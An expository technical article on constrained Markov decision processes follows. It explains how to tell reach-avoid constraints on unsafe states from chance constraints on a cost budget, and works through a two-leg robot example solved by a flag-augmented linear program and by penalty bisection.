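# Constraints on reaching unsafe states and constraints on exceeding a cost budget in Markov decision processes

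## The two constraints and how to tell which one a requirement needs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. At each step, the system is in some state and a controller picks an action. The controller earns a reward, and the system moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Researchers have applied the model to problems such as robot navigation, fishing quotas and battery storage. In the basic version, the controller's only aim is to earn as much reward as possible on average.

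People who build such systems usually also want some bad outcome to stay improbable. They can limit the probability that the system ever enters an unsafe set of states, such as the positions in which a robot touches a wall, or the probability that an accumulated cost, such as fuel, ends above a fixed budget. The unsafe-set limit fits the standard linear program for MDPs once one extra bit of information is added to the model, whereas the budget limit requires a running total of the cost, which can make the model vastly larger. It is therefore worth knowing which limit a requirement needs before starting to compute.

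### The model and its linear program

The probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$ is $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability of starting in $s$ is $\mu(s)$, and the reward is $r(s,a)$. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may be randomised.

Policies differ in how much of the run they take into account. The most general policies choose action probabilities based on everything that has happened so far. A memoryless policy uses only the current state (and the time step, if the run has a fixed length), and a stationary policy ignores the time step as well. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) defines the same classes but calls memoryless policies "Markov". It also uses lottery policies, in which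 the controller draws one of several policies at random before the start and follows it to the end. The controller has to remember which policy it drew, so a lottery over memoryless policies is not generally memoryless.

For many purposes nobody needs the full probability distribution over trajectories. It is enough to know the occupancy measure, the expected number of times that the policy takes each action in each state. For a run of fixed length it is convenient to keep the time steps apart, as in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026), and to work with

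$$d_t(s,a) = P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Summing over $t$ gives the expected count. The expected total reward is $\sum_t \sum_{s,a} d_t(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, which is linear in $d_t(s,a)$. The probability of being in a state at one step must equal the total probability of moving into it from the step before, and this constraint on $d_t(s,a)$ is also linear.

A constrained MDP adds ceilings on expected total costs. With a cost $c(s,a)$ and a ceiling $\xi$, the controller's problem is to

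$$\text{maximise } \sum_t \sum_{s,a} d_t(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a d_0(s,a) = \mu(s), \qquad \sum_a d_{t+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\, d_t(s,a),$$

$$\sum_t \sum_{s,a} d_t(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le \xi, \qquad d_t(s,a) \ge 0.$$

This is a linear program, which off-the-shelf software solves reliably at large sizes. The usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites for this reformulation. *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser, 2025) restates the result for endless runs with discounting, where a cost $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma < 1$. In that setting, a stationary policy can be optimal, though it may have to randomise. The policy recovered from the solution chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability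 $d(s,a) / \sum_{a'} d(s,a')$. If the denominator is zero, the policy never visits the state and any action will do, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes.

All of this works because rewards and costs are expected sums over steps. It is not obvious that a limit on the probability of an event that depends on the whole trajectory can be written as a limit on such a sum.

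### Writing the two constraints down

Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, and let $\tau_U$ be the first step at which the trajectory is in $U$, with $\tau_U = \infty$ if that never happens. A reach-avoid constraint in its simplest form is

$$P(\text{enter } U) = P(\tau_U < \infty) \le \delta.$$

Often there is also a goal set $G$, and the requirement is to get there first:

$$P(\text{reach } G \text{ before } U) = P(\tau_G < \tau_U) \ge \alpha.$$

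The goal form also requires some chance of reaching the goal. Omidi and colleagues build a three-state example in which one action leaves the system where it is. A controller that takes this action forever has no chance of entering the avoid set or reaching the goal, so it meets any limit of the first form but fails every limit of the second with $\alpha > 0$. "Do not hit anyone" is a requirement of the first form, which a robot can meet by staying in the depot. "Deliver the parcel without hitting anyone" needs the goal form. The two can also appear together, as when Omidi and colleagues maximise the probability of reaching the goal before the avoid set, subject to a ceiling on the probability of ever entering the avoid set.

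A goal threshold may be higher than any policy can achieve. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which minimises cost subject to a reach-avoid probability of at least $p$, identifies the states from which at least one policy attains $p$. From other states, the policy prioritises raising the probability. Whoever writes the requirement can check in advance whether it is achievable by computing the highest probability that any policy achieves. If it is below the required threshold $\alpha$, no policy can meet the requirement.

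Control engineers have studied these problems under the name of stochastic reachability. Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, treat the version with a deadline, in which the system must reach a target set within $T$ steps and stay inside a safe set until then. They list applications to aircraft conflict detection in uncertain winds, camera networks that track an evader, and the evacuation of buildings. They also point out the mathematical awkwardness. The reach-avoid probability is the expected value of a sum of products, each product checking that every earlier state was safe, and an ordinary MDP objective has no such products. (An extra bit of state removes them.)

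A budget chance constraint puts the ceiling on a different event. With a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ at each step and a budget $B$, it reads

$$P\Big(\sum_t c(s_t,a_t) > B\Big) \le \delta.$$

The phrase "chance constraint" comes from operations research, where Charnes and Cooper published "Chance-constrained programming" in 1959. In the control literature, a *joint* chance constraint uses a single probability to cover all time steps together. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for staying safe, reaching a goal and doing both, so a paper with "chance-constrained" in its title may well be about unsafe sets rather than budgets.

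The meaning of a budget depends on whether costs are discounted. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) puts a discount factor inside the sum, so a cost late in the run uses less of the budget than the same cost early on. Discounting is convenient for endless runs but wrong for a fuel tank, because a litre burned late empties the tank as much as a litre burned early. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) also studies an undiscounted sum that stops when the run first reaches a target set and is infinite if the run never reaches it. Lu and Yi use $\delta$ for the permitted probability of failure, whereas Omidi and colleagues use it for the required probability of safety.

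### The two-leg example

A robot has to cover two legs of a journey and chooses to go fast or slow on each. A fast leg earns a reward of 1 and causes one unit of damage with probability 1/2, independently of the other leg. A slow leg earns no reward and causes no damage.

We can model this as an MDP in which the robot moves from state Leg 1 to Hit 1 if the first leg causes damage and to Clear 1 if not. Both states lead to Leg 2, from which the robot moves to Hit 2 or Clear 2. Each visit to a Hit state costs one unit. Because Leg 2 is the same state whether or not the first leg caused damage, a memoryless policy cannot react to what happened on that leg.

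If the robot goes fast on the first leg with probability $f_1$ and on the second with probability $f_2$, its expected reward is $f_1 + f_2$ and its expected damage is $(f_1 + f_2)/2$. Both are linear, which follows from the occupancy measure. Suppose the owner has one of two requirements in mind.

- Requirement A: $P(\text{any damage}) \le 0.55$.
- Requirement B: $P(\text{damage} > 1) \le 0.10$.

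Here are four simple policies and what they lead to.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected damage | P(any damage) | P(damage > 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow on both legs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast on one leg, slow on the other | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fast on both legs | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Lottery: a fair coin before the start decides between fast on both and slow on both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

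Going fast on both legs breaks both requirements, and going fast on exactly one leg meets both. The lottery meets A with room to spare but breaks B, because half the time the robot takes the run most likely to end with two units of damage.

Requirement A is a reach-avoid constraint, with $U$ consisting of the two Hit states. It is also a budget chance constraint. To see this in general, take any unsafe set $U$ and charge a cost of 1 for every step that the system spends there and 0 for every other step. The total cost is then the number of steps in $U$, and it is above zero exactly when the trajectory has entered $U$ at least once. Hence

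$$P(\text{enter } U) \le \delta \quad \text{is the same as} \quad P(\text{total cost} > 0) \le \delta.$$

To write the goal form, $P(\text{reach } G \text{ before } U) \ge \alpha$, as a constraint on total cost, suppose that the run has a fixed last step and that the system can never leave $G$ or $U$ after entering. If the real system can leave, the modeller keeps it there in the model, since the outcome is already settled. The last step costs 1 if the system is outside $G$, and every earlier step costs 0. The total cost is then 0 if the trajectory reached $G$ before $U$ and 1 otherwise, so the constraint becomes $P(\text{total cost} > 0) \le 1 - \alpha$.

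So A and B both constrain the damage total. Apart from the tolerated probability, they differ only in the budget, which is zero in A and one in B. For computation, the important distinction is between a budget of zero and a larger one. When the budget is zero, the first unit of cost puts the run over budget, and nothing that happens later can change that. When it is one, the controller has to distinguish a robot with no damage from a robot with one unit, because the second has used up its budget. With a budget of forty litres, measured to the tenth of a litre, the controller has to distinguish hundreds of levels.

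A budget smaller than the smallest possible positive cost is equivalent to a budget of zero. For example, if damage comes in whole units, a budget of half a unit allows no damage, since the first unit already exceeds it. Discounting makes no difference when the budget is zero, at least mathematically, because a positive cost stays positive after discounting.

### From words to a constraint

A requirement stated in ordinary language is about reaching unsafe states if doing the bad thing once violates it. If the system could do the bad thing once, carry on, and still meet the requirement, and what matters is the accumulated total, the requirement is about a budget. A related test is whether the limit applies to a peak or to a total. Randour and colleagues reduce limits on the largest or smallest value along a run to questions of reaching certain sets, but they needed different techniques for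 sums.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) trains policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. One of its motivating requirements is that the probability of colliding with an obstacle during an episode stays below a threshold. A single contact counts as a failure. The paper writes the condition as $P(\text{every state up to the horizon is in the safe set}) \ge 1 - \delta$, which is $P(\text{enter } U) \le \delta$, where $U$ is the complement of the safe set.

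**Collapse of a fish stock.** *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) maximises the catch over 100 time steps while keeping at least 13 units of fish throughout, with probability at least 0.75. The threshold is 13 because in the paper's simulations a stock below that level almost never recovered, even with no fishing. This is a reach constraint, with $U$ the set of states below 13 units and $\delta = 0.25$, because the biomass is part of the current state rather than a cost that accumulates. A cap on the season's total catch would need a budget constraint.

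Randour and colleagues describe a requirement that fuel consumption stay below a threshold in half of the cases. Each action burns some fuel, and failure depends on the total rather than on any single action, so this is a budget chance constraint with $\delta = 0.5$. If the model's state already includes the fuel gauge reading, however, "the tank is empty" is a set of states, and the same requirement is a reach constraint. This doesn't reduce the computation, because including the gauge has already increased the number of states.

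**Travel time.** Randour and colleagues also mention a traveller who wants to arrive within $d$ time units in 95 percent of cases. If actions take different lengths of time, time is a cost like fuel, and $P(\text{travel time} > d) \le 0.05$ is a budget constraint. They assign infinite cost to a run that never arrives, since otherwise a traveller who stayed forever in a state with no cost would count as arriving on time. If every action takes one step, the problem is easier because the travel time is just the step number. The requirement is then to reach $G$ within $d$ steps, which is the deadline problem that Kariotoglou and colleagues study.

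**Money.** Lu and Yi name financial markets, along with energy systems and transport, as places where the probability of a high total cost matters more than its average. "The chance that we lose more than 10,000 this year is at most 5 percent" is a budget constraint. But money, unlike fuel, can come back in, so the requirement must say when the limit applies. If costs are never negative, a total that exceeds the budget at some point still exceeds it at the end. With gains and losses, an account can be 12,000 down in June and 3,000 down in December. Limiting the December loss and limiting the worst loss of the year are different requirements, and only the owner of the money can choose between them. If the only loss in the model is a lawsuit that costs at least 50,000, the 10,000 limit is irrelevant and a reach constraint on "lawsuit" is enough.

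Whether a violation is reversible helps indicate which constraint a requirement needs, but does not settle it. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a building that warms to 26 °C on a summer day, when the nominal temperature is 23 °C, with an aircraft that crashes. The crash clearly belongs in an unsafe set. The warm room could also go in an unsafe set, but a building manager who would not mind ten warm minutes probably cares about hours of discomfort, which a budget can limit.

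A requirement with several parts can put a separate probability on each part, as Randour and colleagues do, or one joint probability on all of them. Suppose a courier should be on time and within the fuel limit. If each part holds in 95 percent of cases, both hold together in at least 90 percent, and possibly no more. Someone who wants both to hold together in 95 percent of cases has to set a joint probability, which is a stricter requirement.

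### Limits that are easy to mistake for these

The most common mix-up is between risk at each step and risk over the whole trajectory. A per-step limit requires the probability of being in $U$ at each time $t$ to be at most $\delta$. A trajectory that is in $U$ at time $t$ has entered $U$, so a whole-trajectory limit of $\delta$ implies the per-step limit, but the converse is false. In the two-leg example, a cap of 0.5 on the risk of damage in each leg permits going fast on both, and the robot then suffers some damage with probability 0.75.

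In fisheries regulation, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches, judges management plans by the probability that the spawning stock is below a reference point, Blim, as its *Criteria for defining multi-annual plans as precautionary* explains. Below Blim, reproduction may suffer. According to Stockholm University's *ICES headline advice does not suffice for sustainable fisheries (part 1)*, ICES caps fishing so that this probability is at most 5 percent in any single year of its long-term simulations. If the probability is 5 percent every year, then over ten years the chance of at least one year below Blim is between 5 percent, if the bad years all fall in the same simulated futures, and 50 percent, if no future contains two of them. If years were independent, it would be about 40 percent. The true figure is probably lower because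 bad years for fish tend to cluster, but the yearly cap alone does not determine it.

The wording of laws can leave this open. The European Union's plan for Baltic fisheries, in the clause that Stockholm University quotes, requires the probability of the stock falling below Blim to be less than 5 percent, but does not specify a period. Ministers set quotas annually, so it is natural to read the limit as applying to a single year. On that reading, the limit could already not be met for central Baltic herring. ICES's figures gave a 29 percent chance that the stock would be below Blim in 2025 even with catches at the lower end of the plan's range.

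Schmid and colleagues (2023) argue that for tasks with a definite end, a guarantee on the whole trajectory is generally more meaningful. Their fishery requirement of a 0.75 probability of staying safe over 100 steps would correspond, if the steps were independent, to a risk of about 0.29 percent per step, which few people would guess. They also explain why per-step limits remain popular for systems that run indefinitely. If every step carries at least some fixed small chance $\epsilon$ of failure whatever the controller does, the probability of surviving $T$ steps is at most $(1-\epsilon)^T$, which goes to zero. No policy can then keep the probability of failure over the whole trajectory under a limit below 1, so the designer has to limit either the risk per step or the length of the run. Per-step limits are also easier to compute with, because the probability of being in $U$ at time $t$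 is a sum of the numbers $d_t(s,a)$ and can be added directly to the linear program.

The constrained MDP proper limits expected cost, which is an average. In the table for the two-leg example, no such limit can separate the policy of going fast on one leg only from the coin-flip lottery, because each has an expected reward of 1 and expected damage of 0.5. Both satisfy a limit of 0.5 on expected damage, but only the first satisfies requirement B. Mestres and colleagues note that a suitable choice of expected cost can guarantee a probability limit, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. Using expected cost as a substitute makes computation easier but loses some reward. The expected cost and the probability coincide exactly when the total cost can only be 0 or 1, because its average is then the probability that it equals 1. Assigning a cost of 1 only to the first entry into $U$ meets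 this condition, whereas counting the steps spent in $U$ does not, since a trajectory may stay there or return.

Then there is a second meaning of "chance-constrained MDP". In the work of Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser the costs, and in one version the transition probabilities too, are themselves uncertain, because someone has estimated them from data. Their constraint has the form

$$P\big(\tilde D_k \le \xi_k \text{ for all } k\big) \ge p_1,$$

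where $\tilde D_k$ is the *expected* discounted cost of type $k$. The luck of an individual run has already disappeared into that expectation. The probability outside ranges over the possible values of the model's parameters.

To see the difference, suppose the robot's damage probability on a fast leg is unknown but equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Going fast on both legs gives expected damage of 0.4 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. A requirement in the style of Varagapriya and colleagues, that expected damage be at most 1 with probability at least 0.9, rules this policy out because it meets the limit with probability only 0.5. Going fast on one leg gives expected damage of 0.2 or 0.8, so it passes. Now let the damage probability be known to be 1/2, as in the original example. Each policy then has a single known expected damage, which is within the limit with probability either 0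 or 1, so the requirement becomes an ordinary limit on expected cost. Requirement B does not reduce in this way, because two fast legs still produce two units of damage a quarter of the time. A reader can usually tell which meaning applies in a paper by checking whether its probability would still describe something uncertain if the model were known exactly and the controller ran only once.

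## Solving a reach-avoid constraint by linear programming

Requirement A limits the probability of any damage to 0.55. The linear program for constrained MDPs can only limit weighted sums of the numbers $d_t(s,a)$, and in the original two-leg model these numbers do not determine that probability. For example, suppose one robot tosses a fair coin before each leg to choose between fast and slow, and another tosses it once before the start and uses the result for both legs. Both go fast on each leg with probability 1/2 and enter each Hit state with probability 1/4, so they have the same occupancy measure. But the first robot suffers some damage with probability $1 - (3/4)^2 = 0.4375$, and the second with probability 0.375.

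The total flow into the Hit states, which is the expected number of moves into them, is 0.5 for both robots. A run that enters twice counts twice in this total, but the requirement depends only on first entries.

### Counting only the first entry

One way to do this is to add a flag, a single bit $b_t$ that starts at 0, changes to 1 when the system first enters the unsafe set $U$, and never changes back. With $1_U(s)$ equal to 1 if $s$ is in $U$ and 0 otherwise, the rule is

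$$b_0 = 1_U(s_0), \qquad b_{t+1} = \max\big(b_t,\ 1_U(s_{t+1})\big).$$

The state of the augmented MDP is the pair $(s,b)$. Its transition probabilities are the old ones, restricted to moves that respect the rule:

$$\tilde p(s',b' \mid s,b,a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } b' = \max(b, 1_U(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This also removes the awkward products from the formula of Kariotoglou and colleagues. A product of safety checks is always 0 or 1, so the model only has to carry its current value forward. Schmid and colleagues (2023) use the same bit with the values reversed, so 1 means the run has been safe so far.

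The goal form, $P(\text{reach } G \text{ before } U) \ge \alpha$, needs a flag with three values. In the version of Schmid and colleagues (2024), the flag is 1 while the outcome is undecided. It changes permanently to 2 if the system reaches the goal first, or to 0 if it enters the unsafe set first. The constraint then requires the flag to equal 2 at the end with probability at least $\alpha$.

The other way is to make $U$ absorbing, so that the system can never leave it. A run then enters $U$ at most once, and we can tell from the current state whether it has done so. *Safe Dynamic Programming* (2021) does something similar. It studies the process only up to the first time it hits the target or the forbidden set, and defines the occupancy measure as the expected time spent in each set of states before then. Omidi and colleagues point out that the extra bit is necessary only if the controller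 may continue after visiting an avoid state. If it must stop there, the absorbing version is enough and the model stays at its original size. The choice can change the answer considerably, as we will see with requirement A.

### The program in full

Suppose the run goes from step 0 to step $T$, and write

$$d_t(s,b,a) = P(s_t = s,\ b_t = b,\ a_t = a)$$

for the probability that, at step $t$, the system is in state $s$ with flag $b$ and the controller takes action $a$. The program is to

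$$\text{maximise } \sum_{t=0}^{T} \sum_{s,b,a} d_t(s,b,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a d_0(s,b,a) = \begin{cases}\mu(s) & \text{if } b = 1_U(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

$$\sum_a d_{t+1}(s',b',a) = \sum_{s,b,a} \tilde p(s',b' \mid s,b,a)\, d_t(s,b,a) \quad \text{for } t = 0,\dots,T-1,$$

$$\sum_{s \in U} \mu(s) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_{s,a} d_t(s,0,a) \sum_{s' \in U} p(s' \mid s,a) \le \delta,$$

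$$d_t(s,b,a) \ge 0.$$

The objective and the first two constraints (starting probabilities and flow conservation) are the same as in the ordinary program, but written for flagged states. The first constraint also sets the flag to its correct initial value.

The third constraint is the reach-avoid limit. Its first term is the probability of starting in $U$. The remaining terms add, over all steps, the probability that a system with flag 0 moves into $U$. Because the flag is 1 from then on, a run can make this move only once, and the total is $P(\text{enter } U)$. The coefficients $p(s' \mid s,a)$ are known, so the expression is linear in the unknowns. One could also write the limit as $\sum_{s,a} d_T(s,1,a) \le \delta$, since the final flag is 1 exactly when the run has entered $U$. For the goal form, with the three-valued flag, the constraint becomes $\sum_{s,a} d_T(s,2,a) \ge \alpha$.

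After solving, the controller's rule comes from dividing flows, as in the ordinary program:

$$\pi_t(a \mid s,b) = \frac{d_t(s,b,a)}{\sum_{a'} d_t(s,b,a')}.$$

The resulting policy is memoryless in the augmented MDP but uses one bit of memory in the original model.

The flag at most doubles the number of unknowns. A model with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 time steps goes from 1 million unknowns to at most 2 million. The actual number is somewhat lower because an unsafe state with flag 0 cannot occur.

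For the goal form with a deadline, Kariotoglou and colleagues compute the highest achievable probability, and so the highest threshold worth asking for, by working backwards. The value is 1 in the target set and 0 outside the safe set. Everywhere else it is the best expected value one step later,

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s'),$$

and at the deadline it is 0 anywhere but the target.

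### Requirement A worked through

In the two-leg example, the flag matters in one place. The state Leg 2 splits into "Leg 2, undamaged" and "Leg 2, damaged". The flow program then needs only three unknowns:

- $x$, the probability that the robot goes fast on leg one
- $u$, the probability that it finishes leg one undamaged and then goes fast on leg two
- $v$, the probability that it finishes leg one damaged and then goes fast on leg two.

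The slow flows are whatever is left over. Since a fast leg causes damage half the time, the robot arrives at leg two damaged with probability $x/2$ and undamaged with probability $1 - x/2$. First damage occurs on leg one with probability $x/2$ and on leg two with probability $u/2$. Fast driving by an already damaged robot cannot cause *first* damage, so $v$ does not appear in the limit. The program is to

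$$\text{maximise } x + u + v$$

subject to

$$\frac{x+u}{2} \le 0.55, \qquad u \le 1 - \frac{x}{2}, \qquad v \le \frac{x}{2}, \qquad x \le 1, \qquad x,u,v \ge 0.$$

This linear program can be solved by hand. The first constraint gives $x + u \le 1.1$, and the constraints on $v$ and $x$ give $v \le 0.5$, so the reward is at most 1.6. The values $x = 1$, $u = 0.1$ and $v = 0.5$ satisfy all the constraints and give a reward of 1.6.

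Dividing each action's flow by the total flow through its state gives the policy. The robot always goes fast on leg one. If it is undamaged afterward, which happens half the time, it goes fast on leg two with probability $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. If it is damaged, it goes fast on leg two with probability $0.5/0.5 = 1$. The probability of any damage is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, which is exactly the limit.

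A memoryless policy in the original model has only $f_1$ and $f_2$, the probabilities of going fast on each leg, to choose, and must satisfy

$$\Big(1 - \frac{f_1}{2}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{f_2}{2}\Big) \ge 0.45.$$

The product makes this constraint nonlinear. The best choice is symmetric, with $f_1 = f_2 = 2(1 - \sqrt{0.45}) \approx 0.66$, and earns about 1.32.

Now suppose the first damage ends the run. A damaged robot never starts leg two, so $v = 0$ and the optimum falls to 1.1.

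| Model and policy | Fast on leg one | Fast on leg two if undamaged | Fast on leg two if damaged | Expected reward | P(any damage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, robot may continue | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.55 |
| No flag, memoryless policy | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.32 | 0.55 |
| Run ends at first damage | 1 | 0.2 | no second leg | 1.1 | 0.55 |

The difference between 1.6 and 1.1 comes entirely from fast legs driven by a robot that is already damaged. Whether that reward should count depends on the real system. If a damaged robot keeps making deliveries that the owner values, the model needs the flag. If a technician takes the robot out of service after any damage, the run should end there, and the value 1.6 includes rewards the robot will never earn. Cases in between are easy to include because the reward in the augmented MDP may depend on the flag. For instance, if a damaged robot earns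 half as much for a fast leg, the objective becomes $x + u + v/2$ and the optimum is 1.35.

The modelling choice can also change which plans look good. When damage ends the run, any $x$ from 0.2 to 1, with $u = 1.1 - x$, earns 1.1, so the designer may place the risk on either leg. With the flag, only $x = 1$ is optimal, because early damage leaves the robot free to go fast afterwards. (It then ends with two units of damage in a quarter of all runs, and so breaks requirement B.)

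In the optimal policy with the flag, the robot randomises only on leg two when undamaged. One such situation is enough because a linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, and at a corner there are no more positive unknowns than independent constraints that involve them. Flow conservation gives one constraint for each state that the system visits, which allows one action per state. The reach-avoid limit adds one more constraint, so at most one state (with a given flag, at a given step) can have a second action. Simplex solvers return corners, but some other solvers may return a point in the middle of a set of equally good solutions, and the policy may then randomise in more places than necessary.

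### A penalty charged once

Schmid and colleagues (2023) keep the flag but do not solve the flow program. They put a price on unsafety and look for the right price. Let $R(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ and $q(\pi)$ its probability of entering $U$. For a fixed penalty $\lambda \ge 0$, one first finds a policy that maximises

$$R(\pi) - \lambda\, q(\pi).$$

This has no constraint left in it. It is an ordinary MDP on the flagged states, in which the controller pays $\lambda$ at the end if the flag is 1, however long the system stayed in $U$. Dynamic programming solves it by working backwards from the last step:

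$$J_T(s,b) = \max_a r(s,a) - \lambda b,$$

$$J_t(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s',b'} \tilde p(s',b' \mid s,b,a)\, J_{t+1}(s',b') \Big].$$

Taking the best action at each state gives a deterministic policy. (Schmid and colleagues write everything in terms of costs and the probability of staying safe, but the method is the same.)

In the two-leg example, an undamaged robot on leg two gains 1 from going fast and pays $\lambda$ with probability 1/2, so it goes fast if $\lambda < 2$. A damaged robot always goes fast, since its penalty is already due. Working back to leg one gives three cases:

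- For $\lambda$ below 2, the best policy is always to go fast. It earns 2 with a risk of 0.75.
- For $\lambda$ between 2 and 3, the robot goes fast on leg one, and on leg two only if damaged. It earns 1.5 with a risk of 0.5.
- For $\lambda$ above 3, it goes slow on both legs and earns nothing at no risk.

The risk never goes up as the penalty rises. To see why, let $\pi_1$ be optimal for $\lambda_1$ and $\pi_2$ for a larger $\lambda_2$. Each does at least as well as the other under its own penalty, so

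$$R(\pi_1) - \lambda_1 q(\pi_1) \ge R(\pi_2) - \lambda_1 q(\pi_2), \qquad R(\pi_2) - \lambda_2 q(\pi_2) \ge R(\pi_1) - \lambda_2 q(\pi_1).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(q(\pi_1) - q(\pi_2)) \ge 0$, hence $q(\pi_2) \le q(\pi_1)$. Bisection therefore works. If the policy for the current $\lambda$ is too risky, the penalty has to increase, and if it is safe enough, the penalty can decrease.

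None of the three policies has a risk of exactly 0.55, though, and no choice of $\lambda$ will produce a deterministic policy that does. The last step is therefore to mix. Let $\lambda_-$ be the highest penalty tried so far that was too low, with policy $\pi_-$ and risk $q_- > \delta$. Let $\lambda_+$ be the lowest that was high enough, with policy $\pi_+$ and risk $q_+ \le \delta$. A lottery that picks $\pi_+$ with probability $w$ and $\pi_-$ otherwise has risk $w q_+ + (1-w) q_-$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

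$$w = \frac{q_- - \delta}{q_- - q_+}.$$

For requirement A, with the policies on either side of $\lambda = 2$, this gives $w = (0.75 - 0.55)/(0.75 - 0.5) = 0.8$. The lottery earns $0.8 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.6$, the same as the linear program. It is also in effect the same plan, because both policies go fast on leg one and differ only in what an undamaged robot does on leg two, where under the lottery it goes fast with probability 0.2.

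With a single limit on risk, choosing at random between at most two deterministic policies is always enough to achieve the best reward. Each deterministic policy can be plotted as a point, with risk on one axis and reward on the other. Choosing a policy at random, with suitable probabilities, achieves any point in the convex hull of these points. The best reward for a given risk lies on the upper edge of the hull, which for a finite model consists of straight segments, each joining the points of two deterministic policies.

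The same picture shows why the penalty method gives the optimal value of the constrained problem. For any $\lambda \ge 0$, the largest value of $R(\pi) - \lambda(q(\pi) - \delta)$ is an upper bound on the constrained optimum, because any policy that meets the limit has $q(\pi) \le \delta$, which makes the added term nonnegative. For requirement A the bound is 1.8 at $\lambda = 1$, 1.6 at $\lambda = 2$ and 1.65 at $\lambda = 3$. The lowest bound over all $\lambda$, here 1.6, equals the constrained optimum. This property is called strong duality, and it depends on allowing the lottery (or randomised actions). The best deterministic policy within the limit earns only 1.5, and no choice of $\lambda$ brings the bound below 1.6.

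### How many steps the bisection needs

The search needs a starting range. Zero is always a valid lower end. For the upper end, Schmid and colleagues use what amounts to

$$\lambda_{\text{init}} = \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\text{safest}}}{\delta - q_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward when nobody cares about risk, and $R_{\text{safest}}$ and $q_{\min}$ are the reward and risk of the safest policy. At this penalty, any risk above $\delta$ would cost more than it could possibly earn. The two-leg robot has $\lambda_{\text{init}} = 2/0.55 \approx 3.64$. The formula fails if the limit equals the lowest achievable risk, because the denominator is then zero. Their algorithm treats that case separately, along with the trivial case in which the highest-reward policy is already safe enough.

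How far from optimal is the lottery if the search stops early? Schmid and colleagues give a bound, which takes only a few lines to derive. Let $R^*$ be the constrained optimum and $R_\pm$ the rewards of $\pi_\pm$. By the upper bound above,

$$R^* \le R_+ + \lambda_+(\delta - q_+) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R^* \le R_- - \lambda_-(q_- - \delta).$$

Take $w$ times the first inequality plus $1-w$ times the second, and subtract the lottery's reward $wR_+ + (1-w)R_-$. The definition of $w$ gives $\delta - q_+ = (1-w)(q_- - q_+)$ and $q_- - \delta = w(q_- - q_+)$, so what remains is

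$$R^* - R_{\text{lottery}} \le w(1-w)(\lambda_+ - \lambda_-)(q_- - q_+) \le \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{\lambda_{\text{init}}}{2^M}$$

after $M$ halvings. The last step uses the fact that $w(1-w)$ is at most 1/4 and a difference of probabilities is at most 1.

For requirement A, the first midpoint is about 1.82, where the best policy always goes fast. Mixing it with the always-slow policy from the upper end gives a reward of about 1.47. At the next midpoint, about 2.73, the best policy is the cautious one, with reward 1.5, and the lottery reaches 1.6. The answer is therefore exact after two halvings, but the algorithm cannot verify this yet, because the sharper of the two bounds still allows an error of about 0.036. Guaranteeing an error below one millionth with the looser bound takes 20 halvings.

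Schmid and colleagues also needed 20 iterations to get below one millionth in a test where a simulated vehicle on a 50-by-50 grid had to stay safe with probability 0.6. Each iteration requires a pass of dynamic programming, but half of the work can be reused. Once the flag is 1, the penalty is fixed, so the best way to continue does not depend on $\lambda$. One can compute that part once and repeat the pass only for states with flag 0.

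### Finding the penalty by linear programming

Bisection only converges towards the right penalty. In their later paper, Schmid and colleagues (2024) find it exactly, in finitely many computations, using two linear programs. The unknowns are the values $J_t(s,b)$ and $\lambda$, rather than flows. In terms of rewards, the first program minimises the upper bound on the optimum at the starting state. For each state, flag, action and step, $J_t$ must be at least the immediate reward plus the expected value of $J_{t+1}$. The solution contains the optimal penalty $\lambda^*$.

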